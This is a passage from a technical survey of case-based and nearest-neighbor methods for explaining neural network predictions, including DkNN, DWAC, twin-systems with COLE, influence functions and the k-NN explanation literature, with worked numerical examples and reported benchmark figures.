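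On six text classification tasks, with k = 75, DkNN's accuracy was never more than 0.4 percentage points below the ordinary network's. In sentences from film reviews, which averaged 20 words, scoring words by conformity highlighted an average of 3.65 words, and scoring them by softmax highlighted 5.79. The extra words highlighted by the softmax method were often irrelevant, such as "fiction" in a favorable comment on "an intelligent fiction".

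A sharper test used the word "terribly", which usually signals a bad review but intensifies praise in phrases such as "terribly charismatic". Wallace and colleagues wrote 66 positive examples with "terribly" in front of words such as "wonderful", then ranked the words in each example by negativity, with rank 1 the most negative. "Terribly" had an average rank of 1.68 under the softmax method, which usually treated it as one of the most negative words, and 7.9 under the conformity method.

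They also used the method to look for shortcuts in a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier researchers had found that certain words in the training data predicted the answer. Contradictions, for example, often contained "sleeping" or "nobody". The conformity method ranked 14 of 15 such words as more important than the softmax method did. The two tied on the other, "nobody", which both always ranked first. When the network wrongly judged that "a man is wearing a black shirt" followed from a sentence about a man in a blue shirt, the conformity method gave high importance to "wearing" and not to the color, which made the error easy to diagnose.

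The method can miss important words. If a review praises a film in four ways, deleting any one of them leaves most neighbors unchanged, so no word may receive a high score. Wallace and colleagues also report that, unlike in image classification, they found no neighbors that a person could interpret. The neighbors' labels were still useful as a measurement. Converting conformity into calibrated p-values, as Papernot and McDaniel do, did not improve the word scores.

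### The original network or a new classifier

As with plain k-NN, the neighbors fully explain DkNN's output only if the user sees every one that voted. With k = 75, DkNN uses 300 neighbors for each prediction on a four-layer network. Papernot and McDaniel illustrate the method with a photograph that a network had classified as basketball, and they show ten neighbors from the last hidden layer, all from the predicted class.

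The original network, like the network in a twin-system, classifies inputs without using the neighbors. The neighbors can explain its predictions only to the extent that the neighbor vote and the network behave alike, and similar accuracy does not establish that they do. On SVHN, the network misclassifies 9.4% of images and DkNN misclassifies 9.1%. They could disagree on as few as 0.3% of images if they make nearly the same mistakes, or on as many as 18.5% if they make entirely different ones. DkNN's reported resistance to adversarial examples depends on such disagreement, because it consists of cases where the vote gives the right label and the network does not.

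Baldock and colleagues selected the 100 images that a network found hardest to classify when they were left out of training but easy to learn when they were included. The network classified 25% of them correctly, while a k-NN classifier at its fourth layer classified 98% correctly. For at least 73 of these images, then, the fourth-layer neighbors supported the correct label and the network rejected it. This selection method relies on the true labels, so it can't be used to pick out such images in advance and switch to the better classifier. But the result shows that the neighbors at a layer can reveal information that the later layers did not use.

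The word scores raise the same problem. When Wallace and colleagues deleted "terribly", the network's softmax probability did change slightly, so the softmax method captured a real feature of the original network that the conformity method left out. The conformity scores are more plausible because they agree better with how people read the sentence, and they are faithful to the neighbor vote. But the softmax scores better explain why the original network was less confident about a "terribly charismatic" actor.

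The choice of stored labels also affects what the vote measures. Papernot and McDaniel store the training labels, so their vote shows the correct answers for similar inputs. Wallace and colleagues store the network's own predictions for the training texts, so their vote shows how the network classified similar inputs, including those it got wrong. Storing predictions is better for explaining the network. Vellore and Jha search only training cases that the network classified correctly, so the two kinds of label are identical, but the user can't see any nearby mistakes. They call their neighbors a check on plausibility and consistency, "not a causal explanation".

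Prediction depth avoids part of the problem because it takes the network's output as given and identifies the first layer at and after which the neighbors agree with it. A developer could do the same with DkNN by reporting how many neighbors at each layer share the network's predicted label and warning the user whenever the pooled vote favors a different label.

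## Weighted votes over the whole training set

*Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (Card, Zhang and Smith, 2019) trains the encoder through a vote in which every training case takes part and closer cases count for more. The resulting deep weighted averaging classifier (DWAC) produces its output only through this vote, so no second classifier can give a different prediction. That can happen when a neighbor vote is added to a finished network, because the network was trained without the vote.

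### Replacing the softmax layer

An ordinary classifier multiplies its encoder's output f(x) by a matrix W and adds a vector b, which gives one score per class: h = W·f(x) + b. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(y = k | x) = exp(h_k) / Σⱼ exp(h_j)

The training cases shaped W, b and f, but none of them appears in this formula. DWAC removes the softmax and treats h as an embedding. It compares h with the stored embedding hᵢ of every training case and adds up the vote weights for each label:

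w(h, hᵢ) = exp(−‖h − hᵢ‖²)

P(y = k | x) = Σ_{i : yᵢ = k} w(h, hᵢ) / Σⱼ w(h, hⱼ)

Here ‖h − hᵢ‖² is the squared Euclidean distance. A case at distance zero has a weight of 1, and the weight shrinks toward 0 as the distance grows. Since h no longer holds one score per class, it can have any number of coordinates. With two, a developer can plot the whole memory and see where a new input falls, though using only two lowered accuracy somewhat on pictures of clothing.

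Suppose the memory holds only three cases.

| Label | Squared distance | Vote weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.905 | 40% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.741 | 33% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.607 | 27% |

DWAC predicts B with a probability of 0.60, although the nearest case is an A. If the system showed the user only that case, the evidence would point to A. Showing only the nearest B would match the prediction but hide the closer A.

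The shares also don't show how far away the cases are. If all three squared distances were larger by 10, every weight would shrink by the same factor and the probability of B would still be 0.60. Card and colleagues therefore show the raw weights. In one example, DWAC correctly classified a picture of wide-legged trousers, which are rare in the data. The nearest images looked similar but had low weights, which Card and colleagues take as a reason to be skeptical. They also use the raw sum of weights, instead of a count of neighbors, to compute a conformal credibility score.

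### Kernel regression and training in small batches

The formula comes from a method that Nadaraya and Watson published separately in 1964 for estimating a number, such as a house price, from noisy examples. The ideal estimate for an input x is the average of y among all possible examples with that x:

m(x) = ∫ y P(x, y) dy / ∫ P(x, y) dy

Nobody knows the true distribution P(x, y), so the method approximates it by placing a small bump, called a kernel, on each observed example. The integrals then become sums:

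m̂(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) / Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)

The estimate is a weighted average in which nearby examples dominate, because K is large when two inputs are close. For classification, yᵢ is 1 if case i has label k and 0 otherwise, so the average estimates the probability of k.

Like plain k-NN, kernel regression works badly on inputs with many features, so DWAC measures distance between short learned embeddings. Kernel methods normally also require the user to choose a kernel width, but Card and colleagues fix it, since the network can adapt by spreading its embeddings out or drawing them together.

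Exact training would require embedding the whole training set again after every update to the network. Card and colleagues instead divide the cases into minibatches (small random groups) and compute the vote on each case's label from the other cases in its group. The training loss is the average of −log P for the true labels, so training moves cases with the same label closer together and those with different labels further apart.

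Each case must be left out of its own vote. Otherwise it would add a weight of 1 to its correct label, and the network could reach a near-perfect loss by pushing all cases far apart, without learning which ones are alike.

Each pass through the training data took about 50% longer than with a softmax, mainly because the researchers embedded the whole training set after each pass to check progress. After training, the system embeds the training cases once and stores only the short vectors.

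### Accuracy and the number of cases to show

Card and colleagues compared DWAC with a softmax model of the same size on nine datasets. They also measured how often a vote among only the k nearest cases gave the same label as the full vote. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Softmax accuracy | DWAC accuracy | Same label, k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 85.1 | 85.0 | 85 | 91 | 93 | 96 |
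| Covertype (forest types) | 77.4 | 76.0 | 76 | 77 | 77 | 83 |
| Lending Club (loans) | 95.6 | 95.5 | 96 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 92.8 | 92.7 | 95 | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 89.8 | 89.7 | 96 | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| Subjectivity (sentences) | 94.8 | 94.6 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Stack Overflow (question titles) | 86.9 | 86.6 | 81 | 84 | 85 | 89 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 90.5 | 90.4 | 95 | 98 | 98 | 99 |
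| Amazon (product reviews) | 74.0 | 73.8 | 78 | 87 | 90 | 94 |

DWAC is less accurate than the other model in all nine rows, so there is probably a small real difference. Card and colleagues call the two models indistinguishable in accuracy except on Covertype, which is fair for any single row because the difference is within the variation between runs.

The full weighted vote explains each prediction by design, but it includes every training case. A short list of neighbors only approximates the vote, and the right-hand columns show how faithfully. On Subjectivity, the nearest case alone nearly always gives the same label as the full vote. On Covertype, which has seven classes and more than half a million cases, a list of 100 neighbors still gives a different label for about one input in six.

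Even with 99% agreement, the nearest neighbors may not determine the prediction. Suppose the ten nearest cases are all labeled A and weigh 0.9 each, for a total of 9, and another 10,000 cases weigh 0.001 each, for a total of 10. If all the distant cases were labeled B, B would win by 10 to 9. Ruling that out would require checking the labels of more than 500 distant cases, even if all of those turned out to be A. Card and colleagues report that most test inputs needed "a substantial proportion of the nearest training instances" to guarantee that the rest could not change the label.

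The table reports only labels, and Card and colleagues don't expect a short list to reproduce the probability well. Agreement is also an average over all inputs. The disagreements probably fall mostly on close votes, as in the three-case example, where a user has the most reason to look at the evidence. A system could display the listed cases' share of the total weight. It could also compute the truncated vote for each input and warn the user when its label differs from the full vote's.

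Another solution is to make the memory small enough to show in full. Wang and Sabuncu (2022), in *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification*, studied nearly the same classifier, but with weights that depend on distance instead of squared distance. One version averages the embeddings of each class and keeps only the real training image nearest to that average. On five image datasets and with two encoders, this raised the error rate by less than one percentage point compared with a vote over all training images. For a dataset of 100 aircraft types, the entire explanation is 100 labeled images and their weights. But these images are typical of their classes, so the explanation leaves out unusual cases that closely match the input.

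When all training images voted, the error rate was lower than with an ordinary final layer on birds, flowers and aircraft, but slightly higher on dogs and on CIFAR-100, a dataset of 100 kinds of everyday objects. On aircraft, one encoder's error fell from 49.4% to 39.9%. Voting can therefore improve accuracy when there are few training images and the classes look alike.

### What a vote weight measures

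A case's share of the total weight determines exactly how the output would change without it. If case i has share v and label k, Wang and Sabuncu show that removing it changes the probability of k to

P′(k) = (P(k) − v) / (1 − v)

In the three-case example, removing the B case at squared distance 0.3 lowers the probability of B from 0.60 to (0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.40, so the prediction changes to A.

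Wang and Sabuncu define a case's support influence as the change in the loss when the case is removed, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true label. If the input is a B, removing this case raises the loss from 0.51 to 0.91, so the case was helpful, with an influence of 0.40. If the input is an A, the influence is −0.40 and the case was harmful. Computing the influence requires the true label, so it can help a developer study past errors but can't help a user with a new input. In one such error, the classifier mistook a daisy for a sunflower. The most heavily weighted images were sunflowers of similar color and shape, while the most helpful ones were daisies of other colors.

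These calculations hold the encoder fixed, but the removed case also helped to train the encoder, and so affected the distance from the input to every other case. The vote weight therefore measures only the case's direct influence. Card and colleagues also acknowledge that it remains difficult to explain why the model gave a case the weight it did.

### Voting rules for encoders that somebody else trained

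DWAC needs its own training run. Many developers instead freeze a general-purpose encoder and run k-NN on its embeddings. The distances are then not trained for the vote, so the choice of voting rule matters more. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (Geirhos, Jaini et al., 2024) compared four rules on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, with neighbors ranked by cosine distance.

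- Plurality voting gives every neighbor a weight of 1.
- Distance voting uses exp(−d), where d is the cosine distance.
- Softmax voting uses exp(−d/τ), scaled so that the weights sum to 1. The constant τ, called the temperature, is usually 0.07.
- Rank voting ignores the distance and uses 1/(2 + r), where r is 0 for the nearest neighbor, 1 for the next, and so on.

The first two columns of numbers below are for an example with three neighbors, labeled A, B and B, at cosine distances of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, with the nearest neighbor's weight set to 1. The last three columns give Geirhos and colleagues' ImageNet accuracy with DINOv2 ViT-L/14, an encoder that Meta trained without labels.

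| Rule | Relative weights | Winner | Accuracy, k = 10 | k = 100 | Best k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 1, 1 | B | 83.2% | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Distance | 1, 0.95, 0.90 | B | 83.3% | 81.5% | 83.3% |
| Softmax | 1, 0.49, 0.24 | A | 83.5% | 82.9% | 83.6% |
| Rank | 1, 0.67, 0.50 | B | 83.5% | 83.3% | 83.6% |

Voting improves on the 81.1% accuracy from using only the nearest neighbor. But under the first three rules, accuracy falls as k grows from 10 to 100, because each further neighbor is less likely to have the right label and these rules don't discount it enough. Distance voting hardly discounts it at all, because cosine distance cannot exceed 2, so no neighbor can weigh less than about a seventh as much as another. Softmax voting maintains its accuracy better because dividing by 0.07 makes the weights fall much faster.

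Rank voting was the most stable, and with CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions, it was also the most accurate (79.9% against 79.6% for softmax voting). With DINOv2, it tied with softmax voting when each rule used its best k. Its drawback for explanation is that the nearest neighbor gets the same weight whether it is almost identical to the input or barely resembles it, so a user must also check the distances to see whether the memory contains anything similar.

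Under rank voting, a short list of neighbors still leaves out much of the vote. The five nearest neighbors carry about 55% of the weight when k is 20 and about 35% when k is 100. The remaining votes can also be informative. Geirhos and colleagues found that the number of votes for the most common label among the 100 nearest neighbors was a good guide to how likely the prediction was to be right.

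### How much accuracy the vote gives up

The usual alternative to k-NN is a linear probe, a linear layer trained on top of the same fixed encoder. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (2024) notes that k-NN takes less computation to set up, since it often needs no repeated training passes. A linear probe is usually more accurate, but it doesn't retrieve training cases that could help explain its predictions.

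Newer encoders have raised both scores. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports figures for Meta's encoder of that name and for the largest version of DINOv2. In *Growing to See* (2026), Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues trained two encoders of the same size on ImageNet with different methods.

| Encoder | k-NN | Linear probe | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 (Geirhos and colleagues) | 83.6% | 86.3% | 2.7 |
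| DINOv2-g (*Perception Encoder*) | 83.5% | 86.5% | 3.0 |
| Perception Encoder, largest version | 86.8% | 89.5% | 2.7 |
| ViT-L/16, DINOv3 method (Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues) | 82.2% | 83.4% | 1.2 |
| ViT-L/16, masked autoencoder (Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues) | 31.4% | 60.3% | 28.9 |

On the Perception Encoder, k-NN scores 2.7 points below the linear probe, which means it makes about a quarter more errors. Its 86.8% is still higher than the linear probe's score on either DINOv2 encoder, so switching to a better encoder can make up for the accuracy lost by using k-NN instead of a linear probe. Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, report a similar k-NN score of 86.6% for an encoder with 631 million parameters. DINOv3's largest version has more than ten times as many parameters but scores 85.4%, so size alone doesn't make an encoder better for k-NN.

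The last two rows of the table show how much the training method matters. DINOv3 trains a network to match the outputs of a slowly updated copy of itself, while a masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. The masked autoencoder's embeddings contain much information about the class, since a linear layer reaches 60.3%. But a linear layer can learn to ignore coordinates that are irrelevant to the class, like the shoe size in the loan example, while cosine distance counts them all. The neighbors would still faithfully explain the predictions of a k-NN classifier on such an encoder, but most of those predictions would be wrong.

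Published k-NN scores are also slightly inflated, because the standard procedure tries several values of k on the test images and reports the best. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) follows this procedure. The gap between k-NN and a linear probe can widen on unusual images. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, Geirhos and colleagues' k-NN classifier scored 58.8% and the linear probe 71.3%. On sketches, k-NN was ahead by 61.5% to 59.3%.

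Some exceptions favor k-NN by a larger margin. *DINO-MX* (2025) reports that k-NN beat linear probing by 10 to 25% on microscope images of blood cells and tissue, and attributes this to class boundaries that a linear layer cannot fit.

### When a language model reads the neighbors

For the best encoder that Geirhos and colleagues tested, at least one of the 100 nearest neighbors has the true label about 98% of the time. So even when the vote is wrong, the search has usually found a case with the right label. Geirhos and colleagues tried replacing the vote with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model that takes images and text. They gave it the input image and its 50 nearest neighbors with their labels, and asked for the input's label.

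Given the 50 retrieved neighbors and their labels, Gemini reached 88.5%, 2.2 points above the linear probe. It scored 69.6% given the image alone, so the retrieved cases clearly mattered overall, but there are no vote weights to show how much each one contributed. Gemini may have copied the label of one similar image, followed the majority, or recognized the object and used the labels only to learn which class names were possible. Testing one neighbor's effect would require removing it and querying the model again, so testing all 50 would take 50 extra queries per image. Even then, if either of two similar neighbors was enough to produce the answer, removing one at a time would show no effect.

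## Explaining a network by pairing it with a case-based reasoner

Developers who already have an accurate network may not want to retrain it or replace its last layer with a nearest-neighbor vote. They can instead build a twin-system, which keeps the network and explains its predictions by retrieving similar cases from the training data. The search for these cases uses information taken from the network, such as how much each feature affects its output. For example, if a network predicts house prices mostly from location, its twin would explain a price by showing a house in a similar location, even if another house matched the floor area better.

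### From pneumonia patients to a definition

Rich Caruana and colleagues at UCLA described one of the first such systems in 1999. Their small neural network predicted which pneumonia patients would die. To explain a prediction, they found the training patient whose activations, the numbers produced by the network's hidden layer, were closest to the new patient's by Euclidean distance. A deep k-NN classifier runs the same search. Keane and Kenny note in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (2019) that the 1999 paper gave no detailed results and no trials with users.

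In the same year, Chung-Kwan Shin and Sang Chan Park in South Korea began publishing work on a different approach that weights the original input features. One of their methods, called sensitivity, sets a feature to zero in every training case and averages how much the network's output changes. In the loan example, if zeroing the salary changes the predicted chance of default by 0.4 on average and zeroing the amount changes it by 0.1, salary gets four times the weight in the search.

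Those weights are the same for every applicant, although salary might matter a lot for a low earner and very little for a rich one. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, computed separate weights for each input. They made many slightly altered copies of the input, recorded the network's output for each, and fitted a linear formula to the results. They then used the formula's coefficients as the search weights. LIME, a popular method for explaining classifiers, later used a similar procedure.

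Keane and Kenny named these systems twin-systems and defined them as a neural network and a case-based reasoner that run as separate modules on the same dataset. The reasoner searches for cases using a description of what the network has learned, usually its feature weights. The definition excludes systems in which a network extracts features and the neighbors then make the prediction. They checked 1,102 search results, read 90 papers in full and found 34 that met the definition, describing 21 distinct systems. Fewer than five of the papers they examined had adequately tested whether the cases helped users.

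### Searching on contributions

Caruana's search counts every activation equally, including those that barely affect the prediction. Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, corrected this with a method called COLE (Contributions Oriented Local Explanations). When a network's last layer is linear, its score for a class is a weighted sum of the activations:

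score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here xᵢ is an activation, wᵢ is the weight connecting it to the class, and b is a constant. The product wᵢxᵢ is that activation's contribution to the score. COLE computes these products for the predicted class and runs an ordinary k-NN search on them.

Suppose an input produces two activations, (2, 1), whose weights to the predicted class are 0.1 and 3. The memory holds two cases, P and Q, which the network assigns to the same class as the input.

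| | Activations | Contributions | Distance by activation | Distance by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (2, 1) | (0.2, 3) | | |
| Case P | (2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Case Q | (0.5, 1) | (0.05, 3) | 1.5 | 0.15 |

A search on activations retrieves P because P matches the input on the first activation. But that activation adds only 0.2 to the input's score, while the second adds 3. A search on contributions retrieves Q, which matches the input on the second activation. Without b, the input scores 3.2, Q 3.05 and P 0.8. So Q gets nearly the same score as the input, mostly from the same activation. In general, two inputs with similar contributions to a class must have similar scores for it.

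If more layers lie between the activations and the output, the effective weights change from one input to the next. In that case, Kenny and Keane estimated the contributions with three existing methods that work backward from the output and divide the score among the features. DeepLIFT gave the best results of the three. Their 2021 follow-up in *Knowledge-Based Systems* introduced a variant called COLE-HP, named after the Hadamard product, which multiplies two lists of numbers element by element. Poché and colleagues caution that any search of this kind depends on how well the estimated contributions reflect what happens inside the network, which other researchers have questioned.

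The computation is modest. On a laptop, computing contributions for all 60,000 images in CIFAR-10, with 1,000 features each, took under two hours. After that, computing the contributions for each new image took less than 30 seconds, and the search took less than 0.05 seconds.

### How often the twin and the network agree

Kenny and Keane measured each twin's agreement with the network, the share of test inputs for which the neighbors' labels gave the network's prediction. They chose tabular datasets with many features, on which unweighted k-NN was less accurate than the network, and then three image datasets. They temporarily removed every training case that the network misclassified.

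| Data | Unweighted k-NN | Nugent and Cunningham's weights | COLE with DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-4 (board positions) | 0.812 | 0.834 | 1.000 |
| Thyroid disease | 0.988 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Nursery (school applications) | 0.790 | 0.878 | 1.000 |
| Adult Census (income) | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| Credit default | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| Bank marketing | 0.936 | 0.934 | 0.967 |
| Breast cancer | 0.895 | 0.930 | 0.983 |
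| **Mean, tables** | 0.911 | 0.933 | 0.990 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.9962 | – | 0.9999 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.9517 | – | 0.9992 |
| CIFAR-10, 128 features | 0.8107 | – | 0.9972 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 features | 0.7832 | – | 0.9999 |
| CIFAR-10, features from a network trained on ImageNet | 0.7048 | – | 0.9838 |
| **Mean, images** | 0.849 | – | 0.996 |

For images, the unweighted search used activations, as Caruana's did. It agreed with the network almost perfectly on digits. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 features, it disagreed with the network on more than one image in five, while COLE disagreed on about one in 10,000. On tabular data, the older sensitivity method averaged 0.944, slightly better than Nugent and Cunningham's more elaborate weights.

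Removing the misclassified cases raises these numbers, because every label left in the memory then matches the network's own prediction. When Kenny and Keane repeated the tests with those cases left in, agreement was lower, although the ranking of the methods hardly changed. The table is therefore better evidence that COLE beats the other weightings than that a working twin will agree with its network 99% of the time.

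The other feature, which is part of COLE itself, is that when a network has one output per class, COLE computes each case's contributions to the class the network predicts for that case. We can call the predicted class in the example A and add a class B with weights 0.3 and 0.5. A new case R, with activations (2, 0.15), scores 0.65 for A and 0.675 for B, so the network predicts B. Case P, at (2, 0.2), scores 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B. The activations of P and R are only 0.05 apart, but P's contributions are (0.2, 0.6), from A's weights, and R's are (0.6, 0.075), from B's, so their contributions are 0.66 apart. If COLE had used A's weights for both, the distance would have been 0.15.

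The search therefore tends to push away cases that the network assigns to a different class, so the neighbors are likely to agree with the network because its prediction helped to select them. This may be why agreement was perfect on the three tables with several classes but not on the four yes-or-no tables, where every case uses the same output. Kenny and Keane suggest a related reason, that an output layer with several classes has more weights for separating them. Either way, the user loses useful evidence such as R, which sits just across the boundary from P and would warn someone looking at P that the decision was close.

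### Similar cases and influential cases

In one of Kenny and Keane's examples, a network classified a handwritten 6 as a 0. Its case-based twin retrieved three training images labeled 0 that looked like 6s. Keane and Kenny (2019) conclude in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* that the network made this mistake because its training data included zeros that look very much like cursive 6s.

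That is a claim about what caused the error, and the search cannot establish it. Contributions show how the finished network responds to an image, not how the image changed the network during training. Suppose a developer put a zero the network had never trained on into the memory. If its contributions were closest to those of the misread 6, the search would return it as the explanation, although it could not have caused the error. Near-perfect agreement on labels would not reveal this problem. A direct test would be to remove the three zeros, retrain the network, and see whether it still classified the 6 as a 0.

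Retraining a network for every training case would cost too much, so researchers estimate the effect instead. Influence functions, a statistical tool from the 1970s, became popular for neural networks after a 2017 paper by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang. Up to a constant factor, the estimate is

influence = g(input) · H⁻¹ g(case)

The gradient g lists how much the loss on an example would change if each of the network's weights moved slightly. The Hessian matrix H describes how the total training loss curves as the weights move. A positive influence means that removing the case would raise the loss on the input, so the case supported the prediction.

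Poché and colleagues point out two differences from a neighbor search. Cases that the network fits badly get more influence, so outliers can dominate, and the Hessian accounts for how much the other training cases limit the effect of the removal. If the training data contained hundreds of other zeros shaped like 6s, removing three would probably change little, however closely those three resembled the input.

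These estimates are relevant to the right question but may be inaccurate. Their derivation assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, which is generally untrue of deep networks, and Basu and colleagues found the estimates fragile. Bae and colleagues replied that influence functions approximate something other than the result of retraining but are still useful for explanation.

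Representer points, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2018, avoid the Hessian by explaining only the last layer. If the developer trains that layer with a penalty on large weights, the score for a class can be written as a sum over all the training cases:

score = Σᵢ αᵢ (fᵢ · f)

Here f is the input's embedding, fᵢ is the embedding of case i, and αᵢ reflects how strongly that case influenced the class's weights in training. A positive term raises the score and a negative one lowers it. Because αᵢ is close to zero for a case that the network fits almost perfectly, even a close match can contribute very little. A case with fᵢ · f = 10 and αᵢ = 0.01 adds 0.1 to the score, while a less similar case with fᵢ · f = 4 and αᵢ = 0.5 adds 2. The sum resembles the weighted votes of a retrieval-based classifier, but it describes an ordinary network. The method requires the penalty during training,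 which a developer explaining somebody else's network can't add, and it doesn't cover how the cases affected the earlier layers.

### Basic checks on fourteen measures

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared 14 ways to choose the training case that best explains a prediction. They included distances between inputs or activations as well as influence functions and other methods based on gradients. Each measure faced three checks:

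- **Randomization.** The researchers ranked the training cases with the trained network and again with a network whose weights were random. A measure fails if the two rankings are similar.
- **Same class.** The top-ranked case should have the label that the network predicted.
- **Same subclass.** The researchers merged the original classes at random into two groups and trained a network to tell the groups apart. If the input is a cat, the top-ranked case should also be a cat, not just another member of the cat's group.

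The tests used two image, two text and two tabular datasets, and each test was repeated ten times with 500 inputs. Nine of the measures are below, with average success rates for the second and third checks.

| Measure | Randomization | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw inputs | Failed | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | Passed | 88.0% | 63.1% |
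| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine, all hidden layers together | Failed | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | Failed | 57.9% | 28.4% |
| Influence functions | Passed | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Relative influence (rescaled influence functions) | Passed | 77.9% | 65.9% |
| Dot product of gradients | Passed | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |

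Caruana's method, Euclidean distance on the last hidden layer, did fairly well. Influence functions did badly on the second and third checks because a few training cases had extremely long gradient vectors and ranked highest for many inputs, whatever the class. The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If the input's gradient has length 1, a case with a gradient of length 100 and a cosine of only 0.05 scores 5, while a case with a gradient of length 2 and a cosine of 0.9 scores only 1.8. Using the cosine alone removes the effect of length.

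The cosine of gradients also depends on the label. For a simple linear classifier, it equals the cosine between the two inputs multiplied by the cosine between their residuals. A residual is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the example's label. Suppose the network gives an input probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for classes A, B and C. It predicts A, so the residual is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A training case labeled A with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has the residual (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), which has a cosine of 0.98 with the input's residual. A case labeled B with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 has the residual (0.3, −0.4, 0.1), and the cosine is −0.84. Cases with the predicted label therefore have a large advantage. The residuals alone did no better than chance on the subclass check, so the rest of the gradient matters too.

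Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of gradients for explaining predictions by similar cases. But they designed the class and subclass checks to test plausibility, and only the randomization check concerns faithfulness. The case that affected a network most may be a strange one from another class, and a method that correctly identified it would fail the class check. The cosine also ignores the length of a gradient, which measures how much a training step on a case would change the network's weights. Ignoring length gives users more sensible examples but discards part of what made a case influential.

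COLE was not among the 14 measures. It would probably pass the randomization check, because its contributions depend on the network's weights, and do well on the class check, for the same reason that P and R differ. Neither result would show that a retrieved case had influenced the network.

### The twin-system researchers' reply

Kenny and Keane describe twin-systems as "much closer to justification than transparency". Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) go further in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, arguing that contributions retrieve cases with the same predicted class and similarly important features. Because this also makes the twin's predictions match the network's more closely, they take it as credible evidence that the twin has captured the network's decision-making.

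The argument is convincing as a description of the finished network. Q is a faithful example of how the network scores inputs like the one in question, at least in its last layer. Agreement between the network and the case-based reasoner is weaker support, because COLE uses the network's prediction to find the neighbors. It is also not evidence that Q affected the network in training.

In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) find the most important region of an image and search its 50 nearest neighbors for the most similar region that also mattered to the network. They describe this as finding where the network learned the feature. To decide which regions counted as important, they covered candidate regions in the training images, continued training the network on the altered images, and measured how well it kept its accuracy.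 Because this experiment changes the training data, it can show which kinds of region the network needs to learn from, but not whether a particular neighbor taught the network a feature or caused a particular prediction.

Another option is to use the same model to make and explain predictions. Ahmed, Barua and colleagues (2022), in *When a CBR in Hand is Better than Twins in the Bush*, argue for using a case-based model directly, and treat theirs as a benchmark for judging methods that explain a separate model. A developer with a working twin could also use its neighbors' vote as the output. If the twin and the network almost always agree, this would lose little accuracy, and the retrieved cases would then determine the prediction. The explanation would still be incomplete, because the network's own prediction would help determine which cases vote.

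## What the learned similarity leaves unexplained

A user can check a retrieval-based classifier's vote by hand, but the similarity scores behind it come from an encoder that may have hundreds of millions of parameters. The user sees only the resulting distances or weights.

Card and colleagues concede that their classifier's weights are hard to explain. In their example from the programming site Stack Overflow, the question title "save data from editable division" belongs to the category Ajax, but one of its nearest cases was "Pass data from workspace to a function", labeled Matlab. As with the wide-legged trousers, the low weights are a warning, but they don't show whether the encoder matched the titles on the word "data", on their grammar or on something else.

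### Which features made a case the nearest

This question can be hard even without an encoder. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, call the usual view of k-NN as "self-interpretable" overly simplistic. They study two kinds of explanation that refer to features instead of cases:

- A **sufficient reason** is a set of the input's features that guarantees the output. As long as those features keep their values, the class stays the same whatever the other features are.
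- A **counterfactual** is an altered input that the classifier puts in a different class. Users generally want the closest one.

In the loan example with k = 1, the classifier predicts default because of case A. The applicant's salary of 0.5 is not a sufficient reason, because someone with that salary who wanted to borrow only 0.1 would match case C, who repaid. Nor is the amount of 0.5, because someone borrowing that much with a salary of 0.8 would match case B. Only the two together guarantee the prediction. The closest counterfactual lies just past a salary of 0.62 and an amount of 0.46, where B becomes nearer than A. The applicant could not learn from case A alone that a somewhat higher salary and a slightly smaller loan would have changed the result.

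An input can have several sufficient reasons of different sizes. Barceló and colleagues describe a memory of all eight combinations of three yes/no features, in which only 011, 101 and 111 are labeled positive. For the input 000, the third feature is a sufficient reason by itself, because every positive case has a 1 there. The first two features together are also a sufficient reason, though neither is sufficient alone. A program that starts with all three features and removes any that aren't needed might remove the third, end up with the first two and miss the smaller reason.

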